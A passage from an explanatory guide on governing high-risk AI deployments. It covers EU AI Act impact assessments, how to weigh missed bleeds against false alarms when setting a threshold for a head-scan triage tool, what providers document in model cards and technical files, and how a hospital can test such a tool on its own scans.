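The hospital's tool is already classed as high-risk because it is a medical device. Using it to order the night queue of scans could also bring it under Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines expressly class a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it performs no formal clinical assessment. The draft may change, and ordering scans is slightly different from prioritising patients. Still, a hospital that switches its tool from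 marking scans to ordering them should expect the second classification as well.

The change may give the deployer a new duty, because the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment applies only to systems on the Annex III list. When a system falls under both routes, its provider follows the assessment procedure in the medical device rules and need not go through a separate one.

### What an impact assessment must contain

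An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before use, of who could be harmed, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) writes that the European Parliament won the EU's version in negotiations, after the Commission's proposal had stressed fundamental rights without protecting them adequately. It was modelled on the human rights assessments that companies had already made for other projects, such as mines. There was little experience of applying such assessments to AI, and Mantelero calls designing a workable method "the elephant in the room" of the Act.

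The current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, requires two groups of deployers to make the assessment. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must make one for any high-risk system on the Annex III list except those for critical infrastructure. Any deployer must make one for systems that score people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reprints beside the article, list education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services. A private hospital could therefore be covered. An ordinary private company that uses a system to rank job applicants does not have to make the assessment,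 although the system is high-risk and a rejected applicant may lose as much as a rejected borrower.

The assessment has six required elements. The table shows what the hospital might write if it lifted its ban on ordering the night queue.

| Required element | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Process in which the deployer will use the system | The tool moves marked scans to the front of the night queue; one radiologist reads every scan |
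| Period and frequency of use | Every night for a year, then a fresh decision |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Adults from the emergency department and wards, especially patients over 80, whose bleeds the tool misses more often |
| Specific risks of harm to them | A patient with an unmarked bleed waits longer than in arrival order, and longer still when new marked scans arrive |
| Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | The radiologist can reorder the queue; emergency doctors can phone about any patient |
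| Measures if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | The night manager restores arrival order; a named doctor reviews the case and tells the patient how to complain |

The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one the provider made. The deployer must send the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, with a narrow exception for systems that the authority has urgently allowed onto the market. Much of the assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky processing of personal data. Since July, deployers have been able to refer to that document or copy the relevant parts.

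The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The EU's AI Office wrote it with help from the Agency for Fundamental Rights and is looking for deployers to try it on their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). Once it is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will offer it as an online tool. Until then, deployers can practise with a free desktop program from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, which rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). They may have to transfer their answers to the official form later, but they will already have done the difficult part of the analysis.

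Article 27 does not require an estimate of benefits, a comparison with working without the system, or a review by anyone outside the project, but a careful deployer can add them voluntarily. M-25-21 requires all three of federal agencies. Their assessments must compare the expected benefit with existing processes and consider the effects of not using AI, and an independent reviewer inside the agency must record concerns for the person who signs to accept the risk. The comparison is important for the hospital because it cannot fairly judge a tool that misses 100 bleeds without knowing how many the radiologists miss unaided. Neither text sets a level of harm at which a deployer must abandon the use, though M-25-21 requires agencies to stop when they cannot properly reduce the risk.

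### Counting errors at two settings

The vendor offers the hospital a second threshold for the same model, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 75%. The two settings compare as follows over a year's 20,000 scans.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds marked | 900 | 970 |
| Bleeds missed | 100 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 4,750 |
| Share of marks that are right | 32% | 17% |

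The second setting catches 70 more bleeds and raises 2,850 more false alarms. Call the cost of a miss c_FN (for false negative) and the cost of a false alarm c_FP (for false positive). The total cost of a setting is then

misses × c_FN + false alarms × c_FP

and the second setting is cheaper only if 70 × c_FN is greater than 2,850 × c_FP. Dividing one number by the other gives 40.7. The hospital should therefore prefer the second setting only if it thinks a miss is at least about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the first setting costs the equivalent of 3,900 false alarms and the second 5,350. If it is 100 times as bad, the totals are 11,900 and 7,750, and the order reverses.

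The same reasoning gives a rule for individual scans, provided the tool's scores are calibrated. Suppose the tool gives a scan a probability p of bleeding. Marking it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it unmarked risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × c_FN. Marking is the cheaper choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which after rearranging means

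p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should mark every scan with a probability above 1/10. If it is 41 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/42, or about 2.4%. In the table, the second setting marks 2,920 scans that the first does not, and 70 of them show bleeding, which is also 2.4%.

The rule fails if the scores are badly calibrated. If scans that score 5% show bleeding only 1% of the time, a threshold of 2.4% marks thousands of scans for radiologists that the stated harms of misses and false alarms do not justify. The choice between the settings also depends on how common bleeding is among the patients. At the outpatient clinic, where 1% of 20,000 scans show bleeding, the second setting would catch 14 more bleeds and raise 2,970 more false alarms. To justify it, a miss would have to be about 212 times as bad as a false alarm.

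### Why the costs are a governance decision

Training data can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to save one stroke patient's life. Engineers can report how many errors of each kind a threshold produces, but neither they nor the vendor have special knowledge of what the ratio should be. The people who choose it also tend to be affected by only one kind of error. False alarms add to radiologists' work and the hospital's spending, while missed strokes harm patients. A group that includes doctors, a budget holder and someone who speaks for patients should therefore set the ratio and write down its reasons, so that a later group can tell whether they still apply.

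Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, even if nobody chose that ratio. With calibrated scores, a vendor's default of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, which hospital staff do not believe. A buyer who cannot change the threshold can still ask which ratio it implies.

The consequences of an error also depend on what people do with the tool's output. The calculation above counts every unmarked bleed as a miss, but in the hospital's planned use a radiologist reads every scan. Suppose radiologists find every marked bleed and 95% of the unmarked ones. The first setting then leaves 5 patients a year undiagnosed and the second leaves 1.5, so the second prevents 3.5 missed diagnoses but adds 2,850 false alarms, or about 814 for each missed diagnosis prevented. If each false alarm takes three extra minutes, the added alarms take about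 140 hours of a radiologist's time a year. Many hospitals would willingly accept this to save three or four patients from a missed bleed. But staff who see 16 marks a day instead of 8, most of them wrong, may start to ignore them, and the extra marks would then no longer prevent missed diagnoses. The formula assumes that the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful when people have to read the marks.

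### Whether lists catch the right tools

A list of uses is a crude measure of stakes. An employer that receives five applications, has a tool score them and interviews all five applicants is still deploying a high-risk system, even though the scores cannot prevent anyone from getting an interview. In July, the European Parliament and Council conceded a related fault in the EU's old definition of a safety component, which risked extending the high-risk class further than the risks justified.

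Lists also miss tools that can cause harm. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, a lender uses a system to assess the creditworthiness of a business owner who is backing a loan to the owner's company. The system is not high-risk because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit, yet the owner may lose a great deal if the assessment is wrong. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft also excludes tools that transcribe emergency calls. A transcript with the wrong house number could delay an ambulance, just as a wrong priority score could.

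The best argument for lists is that a provider can apply them before sale. The provider knows the tool's intended use but not how each customer will rely on the output, so it would have to guess the result of a test based on actual effects. Lists are also harder to evade. Under an open test such as "principal basis", the organisation that would have to do the extra work usually decides whether the test is met, and a deadline gives it a reason to reclassify the system. The Article 6(3) exemptions remove some harmless tools and require little extra work. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, using a form that the July amendment shortened.

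These replies justify lists as a basis for legal duties, where predictability is worth some misclassification, but they don't justify a deployer stopping at the list. M-25-21 takes a better approach because its list creates a presumption and its general definition can still cover a use that the list omits. The definition also covers effects on an organisation's access to credit, so a federal lending programme could not exclude the business owner's case just because the borrower is a company. A private deployer can take a similar approach by treating the Annex III list as a minimum and estimating the six parts of the stakes for everything else that affects particular people.

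### Rights that a total can hide

A more basic criticism of any method that adds harms together, including the cost formula, is that the result can hide a serious harm to one right or one group. Suppose assessors rate a system's effects on three rights from 1 to 4 and give ratings of 1, 1 and 4. The average is 2, which sounds moderate even though one effect is grave. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness, because a simple system with little data can get a low total even if it seriously harms one right. In the hospital, 100 misses have the same cost whether they are spread evenly or fall mostly on patients over 80. Someone who thinks those patients have a right to equal care would not accept fewer false alarms for everyone else as adequate compensation.

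Mantelero traces the problem to the AI Act itself, which pays limited attention to fundamental rights because it is built around "acceptable" risk and product safety. In a later note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) offers a remedy, a method for EU-funded research projects. The note is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right separately. They use no numerical scores and do not average across rights, so a very high rating stays visible even if the system is otherwise harmless.

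Separate ratings also have drawbacks. Two assessors may mean different things by "high", and the hospital cannot set a threshold from four words. Someone still has to decide whether catching 70 more bleeds justifies 2,850 more false alarms, and if they refuse to compare the two, they will end up with the ratio implied by the vendor's default.

The hospital can combine the two approaches by setting limits first and then weighing misses against false alarms only among the options that meet them. Suppose it decides that sensitivity must be at least 90% in every age group. The first setting fails because it reaches only 80% for patients over 80. The second passes because it misses 21 of their 300 bleeds, a sensitivity of 93%. If the hospital thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the first setting is better under the formula alone, by a margin equal to 1,450 false alarms. The people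 who set the limit should see that margin before they decide, because the limit rules out the first setting.

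## What must be documented, and what usually is

The hospital can set a minimum sensitivity for every age group only if someone has measured and recorded the tool's results by age. This usually falls to the provider, which tests the tool before selling it. The provider's documents have different readers, so whether the hospital sees these results depends on which document they are in.

| Document | Contents | Author | Main readers |
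|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, who labelled it and how, what it lacks | Whoever built the dataset | Engineers who train or test models on it |
| Model card | A model's purpose, data, test results and limits, in a few pages | The model's developer | Developers who build on the model |
| Technical file (AI Act, Annex IV) | A full account of design, data, testing and risk management | The provider | Authorities and the outside bodies that assess products |
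| Instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | Intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, oversight and maintenance | The provider | The deployer |
| AI bill of materials | A machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and licences in a system | The provider, usually with a software tool | Security and purchasing staff |
| Deployer's own record | Why the organisation approved the system, on what conditions, and what happened afterwards | The deployer | Its managers, its auditors and the people who handle complaints |

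### Who gets to read what

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of its operating characteristics. A datasheet for the head-scan tool's training data would show whether most of the bleeding scans came from one scanner, in which case the network might have learned that scanner's image noise. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019. After some of that group moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the site made cards a standard part of its model pages, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

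The technical file is a legal document, and the most detailed of the six. The European Commission's *Article 11*, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the file before release and keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists contents that include the main design choices and trade-offs, datasheets on the training data, accuracy for specific groups of people, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. Small and medium-sized companies may give this information in a simplified way, and the July amendment extended this option to slightly larger firms. The maker of a medical device writes a single file for both the AI Act and device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that EU negotiators considered moving medical devices to a different part of the Act but kept them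 under its high-risk requirements.

Neither provision gives the hospital a right to see this file. It gets the instructions for use, for which the European Commission's *Article 13* requires less detail about specific groups. The provider must state the overall accuracy that a deployer can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, but it need only report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Once the rules apply, the head-scan vendor will probably have to record in its file that sensitivity is 80% for patients over 80, but it could still argue that the hospital's instructions don't have to include that number. The hospital should therefore ask for results by age in the purchase contract.

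A bill of materials is narrower and lists only what a system consists of. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, compare using a model without documentation to buying food without knowing the ingredients. The inventory is most useful when a problem arises in a component from a supplier. If researchers find malicious code in a popular base model, for example, a hospital group with 200 systems can search its inventories for that model instead of writing to every vendor. The AI Act does not require a bill of materials by name, but Annex IV calls for providers to describe any pre-trained components they used.

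The deployer's record is the easiest to neglect, because the law requires only parts of it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It does not require the deployer to record why it approved the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would rather they record who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer then calls, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

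The hospital would record the context-of-use statement, the two thresholds it compared, its judgement of how bad a miss is, and the 90% limit for every age group. Without this record, a new manager who sees 4,750 false alarms a year might switch back to the first setting, not knowing that the hospital had rejected it because it missed too many bleeds in older patients.

### What makers of medical devices disclose

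The EU's documentation duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so evidence on what providers write down has to come from elsewhere. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a large US study of the 691 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed as cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. About three-quarters were for radiology, as the head-scan tool would be. The researchers read the FDA's public summary of the evidence for each device and noted which facts it included.

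Of the summaries, 95.5% included no demographic data about the people in the study, and 91.3% included no bias assessment, meaning no separate results by sex, age, ethnicity or any other characteristic. More than half left out the sample size. Among the 323 that gave one, the median was 300. If 5% of 300 head scans showed bleeding, the sensitivity figure would depend on 15 scans, perhaps four or five of them from patients over 80. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity, and only 6% gave a positive predictive value. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had results on patient outcomes such as survival.

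The approval route explains some of this. Nearly 97% of the devices were cleared because the manufacturer showed that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This procedure does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, so a buyer can't assume from "FDA-cleared" that anyone has shown the tool helps patients.

Lin and colleagues examined public summaries, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen more in the manufacturers' full submissions. But a hospital choosing between products also has only the public summaries unless the vendor gives it more. The list also includes entire scanners with an AI component, for which a breakdown by ethnicity may matter less than for a diagnostic tool. The share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share with results of a safety assessment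 fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### What model cards leave out

Hugging Face hosts almost three million models, many of which end up in commercial products. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials from the page of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Of these bills, 16.7% listed technical limitations, 9.8% included a safety-risk assessment and 39% named datasets. Almost every model had an entry in the description field, so a purchasing system that only checked whether the field was filled would have passed nearly all of them, but only 211 of the entries (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

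Some of these percentages are probably too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found information about use under 97 different headings, so a tool that looks for a standard field could easily miss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

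Chae and colleagues got a much higher figure for the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 75% of the models had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. But they searched for safety content by keyword, and their list includes "capabilities" and "availability", which also appear in text unrelated to safety. Their figure is therefore probably too high, and it covers only the most popular models.

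Mamirov and colleagues also graded how much detail each of their 100 cards gave, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and about 65% addressed safety evaluation, though often superficially. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined ten cards and found that all of them described training or evaluation, but developers tended to neglect fairness, explainability and the user's autonomy. These studies suggest that a buyer will usually find a card for a popular model, often with a paragraph about safety, but much less often a result that would help with a decision.

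### Test results that nobody has repeated

Even the results on a detailed card may all come from one organisation's tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

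That party is often not the developer. Many results come from independent leaderboards, and on safety benchmarks the developer was the only source in 0.8% of cases. The share was highest for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%. The 98.2% figure therefore reflects a lack of repetition more than companies evaluating their own models.

Repetition matters because results often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Among all pairings with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, presumably because most had no matching scores to compare. The threshold ignores chance variation, and two honest testers can get different scores by using different settings. Readers usually can't find out why scores differ. For 96.5% of results, the public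 record lacks at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Developers' own reports were worse in this respect than those of independent testers.

A buyer comparing two language models should give little weight to a gap of two or three points on a benchmark, especially if the scores come from different organisations.

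### Learning about a general-purpose model from its supplier

An employer might build an applicant-ranking tool on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Act has required suppliers of such models to keep documentation since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes two sets of documents. The first includes the results of the supplier's evaluations, and the supplier shows it to authorities on request. The employer would get the second, which is for companies that build the model into their own systems.

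The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the employer's set, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the model's size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list. Yet according to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, the documents are meant to give such companies a good enough understanding of the model to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. An employer that has to state its ranking tool's accuracy will learn little about that accuracy from the model's licence and input formats.

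An office that only subscribes to a finished assistant gets less than this, because it does not build anything and so the duty does not extend to it. Article 53(2), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts suppliers of free and open-source models from keeping either set unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such risk for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

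For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the model card is therefore often the main source. Chae and colleagues, whose paper argues for better cards, use policies and licences, found an explicit licence for 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models. An employer can usually also find a model's size and its scores on some general benchmarks. The researchers found practically no relationship between downloads and the depth of documentation, so an employer can't judge from a model's popularity how much more it will find.

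Model cards often do not reveal the conditions under which a model fails. A warning that the model "may generate harmful content" does not show an employer what the developer tried and what happened. Cards also often leave out which other models a model learned from. Developers often train one model on text that another model has written, or let another model grade its answers, and the new model can pick up undocumented habits from the older one. An employer that has rejected one supplier's model for biased rankings could unknowingly buy a second model that learned from the first.

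Results can also stop applying when someone changes the model. If a software vendor trains an open-weight model further to read CVs, the original safety behaviour may weaken, but the vendor can copy the old card unchanged. Use policies are also easy to miss, since only 21% of the models had one in their documentation. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models restricts high-risk uses, but neither the cards nor the licence terms refer to it. An employer could read both and not know that its ranking tool might breach the policy.

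Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that concentrates on where a model came from and treats numerical benchmarks as optional. These priorities are debatable for a deployer. Knowing which older model supplied the training examples would help the employer decide what to test for, but it wouldn't show how often the tool ranks a well-qualified applicant near the bottom. The template's best feature for a buyer may be its space for listing what the developer did not test.

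The largest developers publish much longer documents for their closed models. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score public documentation in late 2025, and rated it about 80% complete for several leading companies and below 60% for most others. But nearly half of the score depended on safety tests and severe risks, such as whether a model helps users build weapons or whether users can bypass its restrictions. A town council could learn much about those risks and still not know how often the model would misstate the income limit for housing benefit. Suppliers are unlikely to have measured this, so the council would have to measure it itself.

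### Questions to settle before approval

A deployer can save time by ignoring the format and checking whether the documents, taken together, answer these questions.

1. Which version do the figures describe, who produced them, and when?
2. For which task, users and affected people did the provider design the system, and what does it exclude?
3. Where did the training and test cases come from, and did any person's data appear in both?
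4. How many cases did the testers use, how many errors of each kind did they find, and for whom were the results worse?
5. What makes the system less reliable, and what has nobody tested?
6. Which other companies' models, data and services does it depend on?
7. What may the provider change after the sale, and how will the deployer find out?

Suppose the hospital asks the head-scan vendor the fourth question, and the vendor replies that its model achieves over 90% accuracy on a large and diverse set of scans, though performance may vary between sites. This answer is inadequate because a tool that never marked anything could also achieve that accuracy, and the caveat about sites protects the vendor however the model performs.

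An adequate answer might read as follows:

> We tested version 3.2 at the default threshold in March 2026, on 4,000 scans from two hospitals that supplied no training data. Of 400 scans with bleeding, the tool marked 360 (90%). For patients over 80 it marked 96 of 120 (80%), and for younger patients 264 of 280 (94%). It wrongly marked 360 of the 3,600 scans without bleeding (10%). We did not test scans taken after brain surgery.

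The hospital can work out from this that 24 of the 40 missed bleeds were in patients over 80. It can also compare itself with the two test hospitals, judge whether 120 older patients with bleeding are enough, and exclude scans taken after surgery until someone has tested the system on them. The vendor's admission that it has not tested something is more useful than a vague assurance, because the hospital can then choose between running the test itself and narrowing the use.

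A vendor may refuse to give such counts because it considers them confidential. The hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the dated test reports that Annex IV will require. A vendor that plans to keep selling in the EU should already be preparing those reports. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital must either test the tool without that information or buy another one.

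### Does documentation turn into paperwork?

People who fill in a form only because a rule requires it often do it badly, and the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face suggest what the result can look like. Chae and colleagues discuss earlier legal research which found that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone, cost a lot to produce and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards have expert readers, which is a fair answer for engineers but less so for a charity's office manager choosing an AI assistant.

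Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely revise documentation after a major update, so a hospital's documents may describe a version it no longer runs. A company can also publish a long safety document mainly to look responsible. A governance team may approve a system because its documentation is 200 pages long, which would be worse than receiving one page and noticing what was missing.

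Testing, audit and appeal all depend on records. A tester who doesn't know which scans the provider trained on may test on the same ones and overestimate the tool's accuracy. An auditor who finds in June that the tool has begun to miss bleeds cannot tell whether an update in March was the cause unless someone recorded which version ran on which day. If a benefits office refuses a disability claim partly because of a score and then deletes the score, the claimant cannot challenge it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out before a complaint arrives, so an office should keep them at least until the time to appeal has passed, as far as data protection law allows.

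None of the audits described here measured whether well-documented systems harm fewer people, and Chae and colleagues list that as an open question. The argument for documentation therefore rests on what testers, auditors and appeal bodies need to do their work, and it supports a short record over a long template. They mostly need versions, dates, counts, names and reasons. For any other field, the governance team can ask which decision the answer could change, and drop the field if nobody can name one. The team can also pick one figure from the provider's documents and ask for the cases behind it, which takes little time and makes it riskier for a provider to invent numbers or make them look better than they are.

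Outside scrutiny seems to influence what companies disclose, though perhaps not for long. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a scorecard that rates developers of large models on their openness. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, as companies released new information in response. It fell to 40 in 2025, when the index used revised criteria and covered additional companies. A provider can stop publishing what it disclosed voluntarily, so a deployer that relies on such information should have a contract that requires the provider to keep supplying it.

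## Testing the model on the deployer's own cases

Even complete and accurate documentation only describes how a tool performed on other hospitals' patients. Before anyone relies on the tool's marks, the hospital should run it on its own past scans and compare the marks with diagnoses it trusts. The scans are already in its archive, so the main requirement is radiologists' time to check them. This tests only the software, so the hospital needs a separate trial to see how staff behave when they see the marks.

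### Why good results may not carry over

John Zech and colleagues gave an early warning that a model can do worse on X-rays from a new source in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gets 0.5. The network got 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

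About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the X-rays by source alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. The network could therefore use the source as a shortcut, as the head-scan tool might use a scanner's image noise.

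In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied partly on shortcuts such as text markers and the patient's position. Developers had taken many of their positive X-rays from different sources than their negative ones. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from those sources but much worse on images from elsewhere.

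A network that has learned no shortcuts can also perform worse under distribution shift. Here x is a scan and y is whether it shows bleeding. The frequency of bleeding, P(y), may differ from the vendor's test, as it does at the outpatient clinic. The distribution of scans, P(x), may differ if they come from another scanner. The probability that a given scan is labelled as bleeding, P(y|x), changes if local radiologists count a faint smear as bleeding and the vendor's experts did not. If only the frequency differs, a new threshold may be enough. If the scans look different, the network usually needs retraining. If radiologists disagree with the vendor's experts over what counts as a bleed, people have to settle the disagreement.

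Developers now know about these problems but have not eliminated them. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026), a review of rules and research on heart-related tools, reports that performance often varies after deployment. For CT tools, it lists the scanner's maker and image reconstruction method as causes.

Published results rarely let a buyer check for such differences. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. None of the inserts broke down the software's own results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only three broke them down by equipment maker. One of those three products, which detects lung nodules on CT scans, found 65% to 69% of nodules on each of four makers' scanners, but it raised 1.3 false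 alarms per patient on Canon's and 2.9 on Siemens's. The test had only 232 cases, from several institutions, so chance or differences between patients may explain part of the gap. A hospital with Siemens scanners would still want to know about the gap before buying the tool.

### Setting the pass marks

People tend to find reasons to accept a disappointing result once they have seen it, especially if the hospital has already signed the contract. The hospital should therefore decide before the test what it will measure, what counts as passing, how many cases it needs and what it will do if the tool fails.

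The hospital's minimum of 90% sensitivity in every age group is a start, but any test gives only an estimate. The uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% interval, calculated so that in repeated tests about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For example, the tool's second setting finds 93% of bleeds in patients over 80. If the hospital tested it on all 300 bleeds that these patients have in a year and the tool marked 279, the interval would run from 89.5% to 95.4%. If the hospital required the whole interval to lie above 90%, it would reject a tool that probably meets the minimum. A more workable rule might require an estimate of at least 90% and a lower end of at least 85%.

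The hospital also needs pass marks for false alarms and for scans that the tool fails to process. If it records the tool's scores as well as its marks, it can test both thresholds in one run. But if the tool fails and someone picks a new threshold that would have passed, the hospital needs to test that threshold on new scans, because it was chosen to suit the old ones.

Ardic and Dinc's proposals for hospitals include such a local check, which they call a site acceptance test. They present their protocol as a conceptual template, so a hospital can borrow its structure but can't assume it has been shown to work.

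### Choosing the scans

The simplest fair sample is every eligible scan from a recent period, including night and weekend scans, scans from both scanners, and blurred images. If a radiologist picks out good examples instead, the tool will look better than it is. The context-of-use statement determines which scans are eligible, so the sample excludes outpatient scans unless the hospital is considering extending the tool's use to the clinic.

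None of these scans should have been used to train the tool or set its threshold. The hospital should ask the vendor whether any of its training data, including public datasets, came from this hospital. It also has to separate the data by patient, not just by scan, since someone with a bleed may have three similar scans in a week. If the vendor wants to adjust the tool to local images, the hospital can supply scans from one set of patients and test on scans from another.

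### How many scans are enough

Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 300 scans, the median sample size in the US device filings that reported one, and 15 of the scans show bleeding. If the tool flags 14 of those 15, its measured sensitivity is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%. A tool with a true sensitivity of only 80% would find at least 14 about one time in six. The specificity estimate is much more precise because it depends on the other 285 scans. If measured specificity is 90%, the margin is about 3.5 points either way.

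To measure a sensitivity s to within a margin d, the hospital needs roughly this many bleeds:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 3 points, n is about 385. At 5% prevalence, the hospital would have to collect 7,700 scans to get that many bleeds, which would take nearly five months. For equal precision in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and has bleeds at the same rate, it would need 77,000 scans, which would take almost four years.

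The usual remedy is an enriched sample, in which true cases are more common than in practice. The hospital could search its archive for 385 scans with bleeding and add 385 random scans without bleeding, so radiologists check 770 scans instead of 7,700. The hospital can still estimate sensitivity and specificity because each depends on only one of the two kinds of scan.

The positive predictive value, however, does not hold in practice, because it depends on how common the disease is. In one Japanese test of a tool for COVID-19 pneumonia, 87 of the 174 patients had the disease. The tool's sensitivity was 88.5% and its specificity 47.1%, so about 63% of its positive results were correct. If only 5% of patients had the disease, the figure would be about 8%.

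Enrichment has other limits. An archive search finds only the bleeds that somebody diagnosed, which are probably easier to detect than the ones everyone missed. If staff choose only normal scans for comparison, they leave out the old strokes and calcium deposits that cause false alarms. The hospital sees only about 100 bleeds a year in the group that makes up a tenth of its patients, so a search for 385 goes back almost four years and may bring in scans from machines it no longer owns.

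A small hospital can't get precise estimates on its own, though it could pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool. A small test can still expose a serious failure. If the tool finds only 35 of 50 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 81%, so the hospital can rule out the advertised 90%.

### Establishing the true answers

The original radiology reports are a convenient but poor standard because they are wrong about the bleeds for which the hospital most needs help. At its first setting, the tool marks 45 of the 50 bleeds a year that radiologists working alone miss. If the hospital treated the reports as the truth, it would count those 45 correct marks as false alarms and the scans with the other five bleeds as correctly left unmarked.

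A better method is for two radiologists to read each test scan without seeing the tool's mark or the original report, and for a third to settle disagreements using later scans and the final diagnosis. At five minutes a reading, two readings of 770 scans take about 128 hours. Rechecking only the marked scans would save time, but it would miss any bleeds in the unmarked scans and make sensitivity look too high.

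An applicant-ranking tool is harder to test because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the employer uses past managers' choices as the standard, the tool can pass by repeating their prejudices. The employer can instead ask several trained assessors to score the same applications with the names removed, then check how often they agree. If they often disagree, the employer has no reliable standard for testing the tool and should doubt whether the task is defined well enough to automate.

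### Measuring errors and calibration

The basic result is four counts: bleeds marked, bleeds missed, false alarms and scans correctly left unmarked. A scan the tool can't process should count as unmarked, and therefore as a miss if it shows bleeding. A vendor that leaves such scans out of the calculation makes the tool look more accurate than it will be for patients.

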